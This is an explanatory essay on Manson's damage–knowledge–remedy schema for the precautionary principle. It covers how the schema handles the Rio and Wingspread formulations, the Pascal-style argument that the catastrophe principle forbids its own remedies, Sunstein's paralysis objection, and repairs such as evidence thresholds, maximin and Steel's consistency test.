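# Manson's three-part analysis of the precautionary principle: damage, knowledge and remedy

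## The three parts of a precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of principles that call for protective action against serious harm before it is scientifically certain that the harm will occur. It is usually summarized as "better safe than sorry". Much of the motive for it comes from past failures of regulation, and asbestos is a standard example. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts that regulators discounted the danger until a link with lung disease was proved, by which time it was often too late to prevent the worst of the damage. Turner and Hartzell's *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004) dates the principle's first major appearance in a treaty to 1987, when the countries around the North Sea adopted a version of it to guide their regulation of pollutants.

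Its supporters do not all state the same principle, however, and two wordings are the most common. In 1992, governments at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro agreed a declaration. Under its Principle 15, governments that face a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as grounds for delaying cost-effective protection. Six years later, a group of scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists drew up a statement at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. They called for "precautionary measures" against any activity that raises "threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if science has not fully established how the activity would cause the harm. *The Precautionary Principle* (Raffensperger, Tickner and colleagues, 1998) published the statement soon afterwards.

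Commentators usually class Rio as a weak version of the principle and Wingspread as a stronger one. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher of science Daniel Steel explains that under a weak version, uncertainty does not justify inaction against a serious threat, while a strong version requires precaution against every serious environmental hazard that is scientifically plausible. According to *Precautions & nature*, no reasonable person could object to the weakest versions, but the strongest would mean fundamentally rethinking regulatory policy.

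The philosopher Neil Manson addressed this disorder in his 2002 article *Formulating the Precautionary Principle*, published in *Environmental Ethics*. He remarked on "the lack of uniformity regarding its formulation", which Turner and Hartzell call a bit of an understatement. But Manson also claimed that every version, however worded, shares one "core structure".

### The schema

Manson's schema has three placeholders. The *e-activity* is whatever people are doing or propose to do. The *e-effect* is a harm that the activity might bring about, and the *e-remedy* is the action that answers it. (The prefix presumably stands for "environmental".) A single conditional joins them:

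> If an e-activity satisfies the damage condition, and if its link to the e-effect satisfies the knowledge condition, then decision makers ought to carry out the e-remedy.

The *damage condition* specifies which features an effect must have before precaution comes into question. Strictly it describes the effect, so an activity satisfies it by having a possible effect of the right kind. The *knowledge condition* specifies how well supported the causal link has to be. With A for the activity, E for the effect, R for the remedy, and D and K for the two conditions, the schema shortens to:

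D(E) and K(A, E) → decision makers ought to do R

A *version* of the principle is one choice of damage condition (D), knowledge condition (K) and remedy (R). D and K are both in the "if" part of the principle, so both must hold to trigger R. A harm that is certain but trivial does not trigger it, and neither does a terrible harm whose link to the activity falls short of K.

Each part can range from lenient to strict, and a stricter version covers more activities or restricts them more heavily. The most lenient damage condition counts only something like the collapse of civilisation. Stricter ones also count lesser catastrophes, then any serious harm, and the strictest counts harm of any size. *Precautionary Principle*, a set of course notes on Manson's framework, adds settings for whether the harm must be global or can be local, and for how far into the future it still counts. Irreversibility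 also needs its own setting, because a permanent harm can be trivial.

The same notes give a prediction based on a well-understood scientific mechanism as the strictest standard for the knowledge condition. Looser standards are prediction by a model, a non-negligible probability and, loosest of all, bare possibility. What Manson called the catastrophe principle uses this last standard, so the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to require the remedy. The remedies range from funding research into alternatives, through regulation and a temporary moratorium, to an outright ban.

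Steel gives two sample versions that share a damage condition but differ in knowledge and remedy. The table starts with the more lenient version and changes one part at a time. The last row is Steel's stricter version.

| | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | irreversible harm | some scientific evidence of the link | substitute an alternative, if feasible |
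| New damage condition | any harm | some scientific evidence of the link | substitute an alternative, if feasible |
| New knowledge condition | irreversible harm | the link is possible | substitute an alternative, if feasible |
| New remedy | irreversible harm | some scientific evidence of the link | ban the activity |
| New knowledge condition and remedy | irreversible harm | the link is possible | ban the activity |

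Only some versions of the principle can be ranked as weaker or stronger. The version in the last row is plainly stronger than the one in the first. But the version that changes only the knowledge condition and the version that changes only the remedy can't be ranked against each other, because one applies on weaker evidence and the other requires a harsher response. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further and uses examples from navigation to argue that it makes no sense to place precautionary principles on any scale of strength. The schema does not support that broader claim.

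Suppose the e-activity is burning fossil fuels, the e-effect is climate change and the e-remedy is a carbon tax. Suppose also that the damage condition is serious harm and the knowledge condition is prediction by a well-understood mechanism. Flooded coasts and failed harvests satisfy the damage condition, and physicists' understanding of how carbon dioxide traps heat satisfies the knowledge condition. So governments ought to levy the tax. An opponent now has to say where the argument goes wrong. She may deny that the warming will be serious, or that the evidence for the damage reaches the threshold. Or she may grant both points and reject this version of the principle, because she thinks such conditions justify more research but nothing as costly as a tax. People who argue about "the precautionary principle" in general tend to fail to distinguish these disputes.

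### Wingspread fits, Rio resists

The best-known sentence of the Wingspread Statement fits Manson's schema easily. Turner and Hartzell take its damage condition to be any harm to human health or the environment. They take its knowledge condition to be a threat of that harm, even if the causes are not fully understood, and its remedy to be an unspecified precautionary measure.

Rio has a usable "if" part, which requires a threat of serious or irreversible damage but does not require the threat to be certain. Its "then" part is the difficulty, because it has a rule against using scientific uncertainty as an excuse where the schema requires a remedy. Turner and Hartzell, following Carl Cranor, point out that a company that takes no precautions at all acts "in perfect conformity" with this wording as long as it does not plead scientific uncertainty in its defence. It could plead expense, or offer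 no defence. Principle 15 does begin by ordering states to apply "the precautionary approach" widely, but the sentence about excuses is the only account of that approach in the text.

One could defend Manson's universal claim by counting the ban on the excuse as the remedy, but that stretches the word a long way. A carbon tax acts on the harm, whereas the ban acts on what people may say in a debate about the harm. One could also read Rio as implying, beyond its wording, that governments owe cost-effective protection against serious threats. *Unifying the Precautionary Principle* (MacLeod, 2004) collects nine wordings, including a roughly similar one by James Cameron, under which regulators are unjustified in doing nothing about an uncertain but non-negligible risk. Cameron's wording fits the schema, but it is a different principle, and a government could sign Rio without accepting it.

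Steel treats Rio's idea that uncertainty is no reason for inaction as a constraint on which versions of the precautionary principle anyone should use, rather than as a version itself. The constraint rules out versions that let scientific uncertainty lead to paralysis. This is probably the most natural reading of Rio's text, but it means that Rio is not an instance of Manson's schema.

An older analysis, by Per Sandin in 1999, handles Rio better than Manson's does. Munthe (2020), in *Precautionary Principle*, treats Manson's account as one of several similar ones that came after Sandin's. Sandin includes a fourth part, the strength of the command, so a version may make its remedy mandatory or merely permissible. Manson's "ought" fixes that strength in advance. If the strength can vary, Rio becomes roughly the claim that if an activity threatens serious or irreversible damage, and the evidence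 is short of certain, then cost-effective measures are permissible as far as the evidence goes. Munthe describes the weak idea similarly, as the claim that acting on weak evidence may be acceptable when much is at stake.

Steel deliberately leaves out the fourth part, how binding the principle is. He argues that what a precautionary principle recommends in a given context is a separate question from whether people there have to follow it, and that we have to settle the first before we can answer the second. A treaty might bind its signatories to a measure that stays optional for everyone else, but the recommended measure would be the same for both. This is a good reason for the omission when a version of the principle recommends something. It works less well for Rio, read as a permission, because hardly any recommendation remains without the question of how binding the principle is. Steel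 therefore has to put Rio elsewhere, in his constraint.

### Rules about belief and procedure

The Rio Declaration's precautionary principle is one of several. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes principles that guide action from epistemic ones, which concern what to believe under uncertainty, and from procedural ones, which concern how to reach a decision.

The German philosopher Hans Jonas offered an early epistemic example when he advised giving more heed to prophecies of doom than to prophecies of bliss. Carolyn Raffensperger, one of the Wingspread participants, wanted precaution to change scientific method as well. MacLeod explains her proposal through the distinction between Type I errors, or false positives, such as calling a harmless substance harmful, and Type II errors, or false negatives, such as calling a harmful substance harmless. Orthodox method guards mainly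 against false positives, whereas Raffensperger's "precautionary science" would guard mainly against false negatives and accept more false positives. John Harris and Søren Holm, two critics of the principle, object that discounting evidence on only one side is bound to distort people's beliefs. The usual answer is that regulators, unlike researchers, have the job of avoiding harm and may set their standards of evidence accordingly.

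Whoever is right about that, a rule of this kind yields a verdict about a substance, and no remedy follows until a further rule ties that verdict to an action. In Manson's terms, the epistemic rule lowers the evidence needed to meet the knowledge condition, K, so it is only one component of a version of the precautionary principle.

The procedural readings start from the rest of the Wingspread statement, which people quote less often. The participants put the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity. They also asked for an open, informed and democratic process that involves the people affected and examines every alternative, including doing nothing.

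A shifted burden of proof translates fairly well into Manson's schema. It amounts to a knowledge condition that a suspect activity satisfies by default, until its proponent shows that it is safe enough. The required degree of safety again varies. One formulation in MacLeod's collection requires proof that the risks are not unreasonable, while another requires proof that no harm will follow. MacLeod would resist this translation because he counts burden-shifting as indirect action, a general stance towards new activities that may or may not lead to a restriction. He faults the legal writer Harald Hohmann for placing it at the extreme end of the same scale as direct regulation. The schema has no place for the democratic process, unless holding the process is itself the remedy.

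MacLeod proposes that all formulations share a concern for action, "loosely construed", to prevent harm in the face of uncertainty. This claim depends on reading "action" loosely, as Manson's would depend on reading "remedy" loosely. If barring an excuse, changing a standard of proof and holding a hearing all count as remedies, every formulation fits Manson's schema, but the schema no longer distinguishes a ban on a pesticide from a rule of debate. If a remedy has to be a measure against the harm, the schema covers the action-guiding versions but misses some of the others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a more cautious claim than Manson, that most formulations share the elements of uncertainty, harm and action, and this seems right.

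### How much the parts leave open

A wording of the principle can fit the schema and still be unclear. Turner and Hartzell tried to make the Wingspread statement precise by revising it one part at a time, but each revision either left a gap or made the principle less plausible.

Their first objection to the damage condition is that it can be unclear what counts as harm. Large-scale spraying of pesticides can harm the environment, but it is less clear whether one person using a little weedkiller does. People long believed that forest fires always harm the environment, and ecologists now think otherwise. Harms can also conflict. Genetically modified crops might relieve hunger but damage ecosystems, so a principle that protects "human health or the environment" can be used to argue both for and against them.

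The knowledge condition needs a threshold for how much evidence of harm counts as a threat. If the slightest sign is enough, every risky activity poses a threat. If preliminary evidence is required, somebody has to decide how much, and each increase excludes more of the uncertain cases the principle was meant to cover. The Wingspread group did not settle on one threshold. The newsletter in which Raffensperger and colleagues published the statement also contains a fact sheet that makes "substantial scientific evidence of any kind" the trigger for action, and an article by Joel Tickner that advises people to act "based on suspicion rather than proof".

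Turner and Hartzell suspect that the principle is plausible only because it is vague, and that nobody can therefore meet Manson's requirement that "the component concepts should be clearly defined". They base this on successive repairs to a single wording, which is weak evidence for a claim about all wordings. Steel's two samples are much more definite than the Wingspread statement, though still not exact, and a definite version may not be a sensible one.

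Turner and Hartzell's best point concerns the remedy. "Precautionary measure" covers four different things: abstaining from the activity, preventing the harm by making it less likely, mitigating it by reducing its size, and repairing the damage afterwards. The Wingspread Statement does not specify which is required, or who must act and pay. So Turner and Hartzell consider a version that requires contributors to the activity to take the measures they themselves judge most effective. But judging effectiveness requires causal knowledge, and the principle applies precisely where that knowledge is missing. A weaker knowledge condition brings the principle into play sooner, when people know less about what would work. Requiring cost-effective measures, as the Rio Declaration does, limits precaution, but it brings back the cost-benefit analysis that the principle's supporters wanted to avoid, which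 also requires knowledge of the causes.

This tension affects some remedies more than others. Suppose a fish farm wants to raise genetically modified salmon, and nobody knows whether or how escaped fish would harm wild ones. Stronger nets, sterile fish and inland tanks each block a particular route to harm, so choosing among them requires some idea of how the harm would occur. Banning the salmon requires much less knowledge, because it blocks every route. Ignorance of causes therefore makes a precautionary principle more likely to support a ban. But a ban has effects too, and these may also be unknown.

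## The argument that the remedy may be forbidden too

Manson used the unknown effects of remedies to attack the catastrophe principle, the version of the precautionary principle that requires a remedy whenever a catastrophe is possible. A catastrophe is possible in this epistemic sense if nothing anyone knows rules it out, however unlikely it is. So if nobody can rule out that a new crop will wipe out the world's harvests, the principle requires decision makers to act against the crop, even with no evidence that it will do so and no estimate of the odds.

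Versions of the objection appeared before 2002. Manson published one in 1999, and Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002), in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, also find the objection in a 1996 paper by W. J. McKinney. Manson relies on a comparison with Pascal's wager to make it.

### Pascal's wager and the many gods

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist. If God exists, believers gain infinite happiness, whereas the costs of believing are finite. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, state the argument in terms of expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up. If p is the probability that God exists, and f is the finite value of having believed in a God who doesn't exist, then the expected utility of believing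 is:

(p × ∞) + ((1 − p) × f) = ∞

The expected utility of not believing is finite for any probability of God's existence above zero, so the wager should persuade anyone who thinks there is even a slight chance that God exists.

The many gods objection to Pascal's wager is that other gods are possible too. In *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, Clarke (2009) uses the example of Thor, who might admit to heaven only those who believe in him and no other god. Turner and Hartzell imagine a God who rewards people for following the evidence and severely punishes those whose reason for believing is to avoid future harm. If the slightest chance is enough, Pascal's reasoning supports both believing in God and not believing.

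Turner and Hartzell explain Manson's parallel by treating belief as a precaution against eternal suffering. This changes Pascal's argument a little, because Hájek and Jackson doubt that he thought damnation infinitely bad. But the parallel needs only an outcome so extreme that its probability seems not to matter. Two decision tables give a reconstruction of it. In this one, only inaction risks catastrophe:

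| | The activity would cause a catastrophe | The activity would be harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Enact the remedy | cost of the remedy | cost of the remedy |
| Do nothing | catastrophe | no loss |

Anyone who refuses to accept even the slightest chance of catastrophe will enact the remedy, since the only catastrophe is in the bottom row. But the table leaves out a possibility, just as Pascal left out Thor. Adding it gives:

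| | The activity would cause a catastrophe | The remedy would cause a catastrophe | Neither would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enact the remedy | cost of the remedy | catastrophe | cost of the remedy |
| Do nothing | catastrophe | no loss | no loss |

Now there is a catastrophe in each row, and the reasoning that ruled out doing nothing rules out the remedy as well.

### The argument step by step

The tables show why the catastrophe principle is a poor guide. To show that it gives contradictory orders, the argument needs a few more steps, which are again a reconstruction:

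1. If an activity could possibly cause a catastrophe, decision makers must prevent that activity.
2. Enacting a remedy is itself an activity.
3. Any remedy could possibly cause a catastrophe.
4. So decision makers must not enact any remedy (from 1, 2 and 3).
5. But if some activity could possibly cause a catastrophe, decision makers must enact a remedy against it (from 1).
6. So whenever the principle requires a remedy, it also forbids that remedy (from 4 and 5).

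Step 1 is the catastrophe principle itself, with prevention as the remedy, so a critic can assume it for the sake of argument. But whether the principle conflicts with itself depends on the remedy. If it required only research into the danger, then applying it to that remedy would require research into the dangers of doing research, which is silly but not contradictory. A ban does produce the conflict, since nobody can both enact a ban and prevent it. Steel notes that milder precautions can produce it too, if their possible harms are enough for the principle to recommend avoiding or substantially restricting them.

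A defender might deny that remedies count as activities and remove the conflict by drafting the principle to cover only new technologies. But this restriction is hard to justify, because people starving in a famine have no reason to care whether a pesticide or a ban on pesticides caused it. Sandin has suggested a subtler restriction, that a precaution is always against one particular danger. Giving antibiotics to surgical patients is then precautionary with respect to infection, and the spread of resistant bacteria is a separate matter. Steel replies that nobody deciding how to prescribe antibiotics has a good reason to ignore resistance.

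Others argue that the duty not to cause harm is stronger than the duty to do good, which might seem to favour restricting a dangerous activity over allowing it for its benefits. Steel points out that a government acts when it regulates, so harms from the regulation fall under the stronger duty, while protecting the public falls under the weaker one. If anything, the distinction counts against the remedy. Even Sandin and colleagues, who defend the precautionary principle, think it should apply to the measures it prescribes, so step 2 seems to hold.

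Step 3, that any remedy could possibly cause a catastrophe, is more doubtful. Sandin and colleagues illustrate the idea with someone who takes tomorrow off work and, through a chaotic chain of events, starts a world war. The natural response is that we know this won't happen. In the same everyday sense of "know", we also know that replacing one food colouring with another won't end civilisation. If this kind of knowledge is enough to rule out a catastrophe, some remedies are safe and step 3 is false.

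However, a defender who uses the everyday standard of knowledge for remedies has to use it for activities too, and it would exempt many of the activities that a principle triggered by bare possibility was supposed to cover. If only complete certainty can rule out a catastrophe, hardly any can be ruled out for activities or remedies, and step 3 is true. The argument therefore works against every remedy on the strict standard. On the everyday standard, it still works against some of the drastic remedies proposed for catastrophic threats. For example, nobody knows, even in the everyday sense, that abruptly ending the use of fossil fuels would not lead to disaster.

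The obvious way to remove the contradiction is to require decision makers to enact the remedy unless it could itself cause a catastrophe. But on the strict standard every remedy could cause a catastrophe, so the exemption would always apply and the principle would never require a remedy. A narrower exemption, only for remedies more likely than the activity to cause a catastrophe, would still require some remedies. However, it would abandon the catastrophe principle, because the decision would then depend on likelihood.

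### Fossil fuels, with numbers

Manson's example was climate policy. Burning fossil fuels might cause a climate catastrophe, so the catastrophe principle requires deep cuts in emissions. But according to Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, Manson replied that the cuts could conceivably cause a worldwide depression, the rise of militarist regimes and then global thermonuclear war. In Clarke's retelling, American democracy gives way to dictatorship. Either story requires a long chain of events and seems much less likely than serious damage from warming.

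The catastrophe principle can't make use of that judgement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100 if governments do not ban fossil fuels and 1 in 10,000 if they do. The ban makes catastrophe a hundred times less likely. If a catastrophe would be equally bad either way, with a loss of C, and the ban's other costs come to k, then the ban has the lower expected loss whenever:

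C/10,000 + k < C/100

This simplifies to k < 0.0099C, so the ban is worth enacting unless its other costs exceed about 1% of the loss from a catastrophe. If C is the loss from the collapse of civilisation, even a very expensive ban could be worth enacting. The catastrophe principle provides no such threshold, because its knowledge condition is met whenever a catastrophe is possible, whether the probability is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. Swapping the two probabilities, so that the ban became the main danger, would not change what the principle requires or forbids.

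One might try to justify ignoring the odds by saying that a catastrophe is infinitely bad. A 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe and a 1 in 10,000 chance would then have the same infinite expected loss. Rendall objects that burning as much fuel as possible would also have infinite expected value, because it has some chance of saving the planet. It might provoke voters into electing a green government, or prompt benevolent aliens to step in. He concludes that the loss from human extinction would be enormous but finite, so probabilities still matter. Increasing emissions is much more likely than cutting them to leave the world permanently impoverished.

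Even infinite stakes may not make the odds irrelevant. Hájek and Jackson discuss a choice between a 0.9 chance and a 0.1 chance of an infinite reward, and find it obvious that one should prefer the 0.9 chance. If they are right, the difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 matters whether or not C is finite, and leaving it out of the catastrophe principle is a mistake.

### How much the argument establishes

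Manson concludes that a catastrophic effect "cannot rationally compel us to impose an e-remedy unless we also know" that the remedy will not itself have catastrophic results. This is best read as saying that the possibility of catastrophe is not enough *by itself* to justify a remedy. Evidence about how likely each catastrophe is can supply the rest of the case. The conclusion would be far too strong if it required proof that a remedy is safe before anyone enacts it, because the invented numbers make a good case for the ban even though nobody knows it to be safe.

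The conclusion applies to one extreme version of the precautionary principle, as Turner and Hartzell note. They choose to criticize the Wingspread principle partly because it appears to escape Manson's criticism. Sandin and colleagues say they found no authoritative formulation that requires precautions without any particular evidence of a hazard. According to the philosopher Hopster, it is well established in the literature that a plausible version must ignore catastrophes that are improbable enough.

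Still, people have endorsed something like the extreme version. Clarke quotes the final declaration of a 1994 European conference called Seas at Risk, under which "even a small amount of doubt" about safety is enough to stop an activity if the worst case is serious enough. The wording doesn't specify whether the doubt needs any evidence behind it, so it is unclear whether this is the catastrophe principle.

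The argument also doesn't refute every strong version. One such version bans an activity when there is credible scientific evidence that it could cause a catastrophe. A critic could use the argument against this version only with credible scientific evidence that the ban could also cause a catastrophe. If there is such evidence, as there sometimes will be, the rule both requires and forbids the ban. Otherwise it only requires the ban.

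A rule that contradicts itself is different from a rule that gives conflicting orders in some circumstances. "Close the gate and leave it open" contradicts itself, so nobody could ever obey it. "Do whatever either of your parents asks" fails only when the parents disagree. Strictly speaking, even the catastrophe principle is of the second kind, because its orders conflict only when people cannot rule out that the remedy would cause a catastrophe. But if that is true of every remedy, the principle fails as often as a self-contradictory rule would. How often versions with a stricter knowledge condition fail is a factual question.

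### Sunstein's charge of paralysis

In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the conflicts are very common. He criticizes a rule that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the costs are high. Unlike the catastrophe principle, this rule covers risks short of catastrophe and requires at least minimal scientific plausibility. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he calls such a rule "literally paralyzing" because it forbids inaction, strict regulation and everything in between.

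In one of his examples, long testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but delays their access to good ones. In others, a ban on nuclear power is likely to increase the use of fossil fuels, and the substitutes for asbestos carry their own risks. None of these examples depends on a militarist regime. Clarke treats the loss of benefits as a different form of the paradox from Manson's, in which the remedy itself does harm. The difference hardly matters to a patient who dies waiting for a drug, and Sunstein uses both forms.

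Sunstein also argues that the expense of regulation can cause deaths, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. He considers a proposal to lower the limit on arsenic in American drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion. In the worst case, the old limit might have caused over 100 deaths a year, but the new one might have saved as few as six lives. It would have cost over $200 million a year. Estimates of the spending that leads to one extra death ranged from $7 million to $50 million, so $200 million would lead to about 4 to 29 deaths. A careful study suggested $15 million, which implies about 13 deaths. The Environmental Protection Agency also worried that higher water bills would drive people to private wells with high levels of contamination. Sunstein does not endorse any of the estimates, and he grants that the link between regulatory spending and deaths is disputed. But the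 precautionary principle he criticizes requires only that a risk be plausible, and these risks are plausible.

If conflicts are this common, it is puzzling that people find the principle useful. Clarke argues that people usually apply it to a single proposed activity, so they notice the conflict only if they think to apply it to the remedy as well. Sunstein adds that some risks come to mind much more easily than others. During the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, people took many precautions, and he thinks some of these, such as extra driving, very likely increased their danger.

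The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on Alan Randall, objects that Sunstein attacks a straw man by assuming that any risk triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are typically balanced. His argument does not really depend on the second assumption. If both options exceed a low risk threshold, a rule based only on that threshold will forbid both, even if one is far more dangerous, as the fossil-fuel numbers showed. The first assumption matters more, since most formulations require a serious harm. That requirement removes many of the conflicts, but not all. Reactors and coal plants can both cause serious harm, so a version limited to serious harms could still count against both building reactors and banning them.

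## Replies that change the rule or its conditions

Defenders of the precautionary principle have mostly answered these conflicts by changing the rule. In doing so, they have to avoid what Steel calls the dilemma objection. Critics say that weak versions are trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, and that strong versions are incoherent, for reasons like those Manson and Sunstein gave. A good revision therefore has to be coherent and still give guidance in hard cases.

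### A minimum-evidence threshold

One common repair adds a threshold to the knowledge condition, so that decision makers ignore any risk below a fixed level of likelihood or evidence. The idea comes from the legal maxim that courts should not concern themselves with trifles, such as the theft of one cent. In the 1980s the US Food and Drug Administration applied this idea to chemicals. Many substances can in principle cause cancer, but the agency thought regulators should ignore those that are extremely unlikely to do so in the quantities people consume. For certain food additives, the lifetime cancer risk is about 1 in 19 billion.

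A threshold deals well with far-fetched catastrophes. Suppose again that the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100 without a ban on fossil fuels and 1 in 10,000 with one. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the rule requires the ban without also counting against it. But Steel points out that the conflict returns whenever the remedy's own harms pass the threshold. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, the rule counts against both the ban and its absence, so a fixed threshold separates an activity from its remedy only if it happens to fall between their two probabilities of catastrophe.

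Thresholds also cause problems when risks add up. Suppose a regulator ignores any chance of catastrophe below 1 in 1,000 and considers ten products, each with an independent chance of 1 in 2,000. All ten pass when considered one at a time, but the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 1 in 200. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves a related result. If a version of the principle has a threshold and also allows some trade-offs between catastrophic risks and ordinary benefits, its ranking of whole policies can conflict with its rankings of their parts. To avoid this, a regulator would have to evaluate every product and policy at once, which nobody can do.

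It is also unclear who should set the threshold of evidence. Carter and Peterson, in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, argue that it can't be the same for every harm. Regulators should need less evidence to stop an experimental reactor if a meltdown would kill ten billion people than if it would kill ten. Somebody then has to judge how bad each harm is. An environmental regulator will think the extinction of a species of Alaskan salmon severe, but a construction company that wants to build there will not. If anyone's judgement of severity is enough to lower the threshold, it will be low in almost every case, because nearly any damage is severe for someone. Averaging the judgements doesn't help, according to Carter and Peterson, because each side has a fixed interest in exaggerating or downplaying the damage. The average would stay much the same however bad the damage was,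 so the threshold would in effect be fixed again.

Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen replied that every rule for weighing costs faces competing interests, and that ordinary politics exists to settle them. Carter and Peterson answer that their problem concerns formulating the rule as well as applying it, and that a democratic decision would be another kind of averaging. Steglich-Petersen seems to have the stronger argument. The construction company may not care about salmon, but its directors would care about a meltdown that killed ten billion people, so the average would change. The puzzle is serious when people dispute how bad a harm is, but much less so for catastrophes.

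Carter and Peterson have a second puzzle, about unreliable estimates. Suppose someone estimates that a substance has a 1 in a billion chance of causing cancer, but the estimate has only a 1% chance of being right. Multiplying the two figures gives 1 in 100 billion, so the less reliable the estimate, the safer the substance looks. That is backwards. However, the multiplication leaves out the 99% chance that the estimate is wrong. If the risk in that case is 1 in 1,000, the overall probability is:

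(0.01 × 1/1,000,000,000) + (0.99 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/1,000

This is a million times the original estimate, as it should be. The remaining difficulty is that, in practice, regulators often have no good figure for the risk if the estimate is wrong.

### Leaving out some of the remedy's harms

Sandin suggests that a precaution is always against one particular danger. This narrows the harms that count but leaves the evidence requirement unchanged. The suggestion is more plausible as a point about how people frame decisions. A doctor with one surgical patient may reasonably prescribe antibiotics, while a health service setting a policy for all patients may reasonably withhold them, because bacterial resistance builds up over many prescriptions. Any decision rule can lead to different choices in these two cases. Steel grants this but replies that the principle conflicts with itself even within a single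 framing. Applied only to the policy for all patients, it recommends antibiotics because of infection and opposes them because of resistance.

Steel points out that a government acts when it regulates, so ranking the duty not to harm above the duty to help can't justify a ban. The ranking might still persuade a private firm to withhold a product. Suppose a firm has a chemical that would protect crops but might poison a river. Selling it risks doing harm, whereas withholding it only fails to help, so the ranking favours withholding it.

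### Comparing worst cases

A more radical change is to drop the trigger and compare the options directly. The maximin rule chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It ranks the options, so it can't both require and forbid a remedy, though options tie if their worst outcomes are equally bad.

As a general rule, maximin is far too cautious. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option is worth 7 if things go well and 6 if they go badly, while another is worth 15 or 5. Maximin chooses the first, even if things have a 99% chance of going well. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricts the rule, using criteria from John Rawls, to cases that meet four conditions:

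1. Decision makers have no reliable knowledge of how likely the outcomes are.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so only credible threats count.

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. He thinks climate change also meets the conditions, and that people who disagree about climate precautions are really disagreeing about whether it does. The fourth condition excludes Manson's path from emissions cuts to nuclear war, unless someone can show that it is credible. If a remedy carries a credible risk of catastrophe, it no longer guarantees an acceptable minimum, and the rule doesn't apply.

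Steel complains that this leaves only easy cases. On his reading, the conditions require a precaution that costs very little and is sure to prevent the catastrophe. Nobody needs a special principle to favour such a precaution, and several rules that disagree in other cases would recommend it. A defender can read the second condition, that people care little about gains, differently. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Aldred takes this condition to be met when no amount of gains could outweigh the bad outcome, so even an expensive precaution could qualify. This makes the rule relevant to hard cases, but opponents of an expensive precaution often deny that the bad outcome outweighs any amount of gains.

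Steel also objects that the easy cases give no guidance about what to do when the conditions fail. A lake that is dying for unknown reasons, an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, illustrates the problem. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would harm land animals that drink the water. Hansson values the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5:

| | Only iron acetate saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
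|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, doing nothing is the better choice because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for adding iron acetate. Minimax regret, another cautious rule, compares options by how far each can fall short of the best option in the same column. Adding iron acetate falls short by at most 5 and doing nothing by as much as 7, so under this rule adding it is better. Hansson thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case, while supporters of minimax regret want to give some weight to lost benefits. Agreement about insurance doesn't settle which of them is right.

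### Steel's consistency requirement

Steel keeps the damage condition, knowledge condition and remedy, which he calls the "tripod", but lets decision makers adjust them to the case. He also keeps his constraint that uncertainty must not lead to paralysis. He denies that this constraint is trivial, because it counts against relying only on cost-benefit analysis when nobody can supply the probabilities that the analysis needs.

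Steel answers the charge of incoherence with proportionality, a word other defenders had already used for the idea that a precaution should match the risk. He finds that idea too vague to help, since even mild measures can trigger the principle, so he divides proportionality into two requirements. Consistency requires that the version of the principle used to justify a remedy not also recommend against that remedy. Efficiency requires choosing the least costly remedy that passes this test.

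The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how he selects a version of the principle. Decision makers first choose a safety target and treat failure to meet it as the relevant harm. They then choose the loosest knowledge condition that keeps the principle consistent.

Suppose the target is to avoid catastrophe, and the version requires governments to prevent a catastrophe whenever there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which an activity could cause it. This is close to a version that Steel favours. The test then works as follows for a carbon tax:

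1. Burning fossil fuels could cause severe harm to many millions of people, so it meets the damage condition.
2. Scientists know of a plausible mechanism, so it also meets the knowledge condition. The version recommends a remedy, and a high enough carbon tax is a candidate.
3. The same version now applies to the tax. An effective tax would reduce world output by an estimated 1% to 3.5% by 2050. That is expensive, but there is no plausible mechanism by which it leads to a catastrophe, so the version doesn't recommend against it.
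4. The tax passes. Governments should levy it unless a cheaper remedy also passes and meets the target.

The tax would fail at step 3 if mere possibility were enough to meet the knowledge condition, because the tax could possibly lead to nuclear war. Steel's procedure therefore rules out the catastrophe principle and requires a stricter knowledge condition.

Now suppose that governments have waited so long that only solar geoengineering, which cools the planet by reflecting sunlight, could still prevent catastrophic warming. Stefánsson uses this technology as an example of a remedy that might reduce the danger from warming but increase the danger of harms nobody has foreseen. Suppose further that scientists find a plausible mechanism by which it could cause famine across several continents. The test goes differently:

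1. Warming meets both conditions, as before, so the version recommends geoengineering.
2. Geoengineering also meets both conditions, so the version recommends preventing it.
3. The version fails the consistency requirement, and nobody may use it to justify geoengineering.

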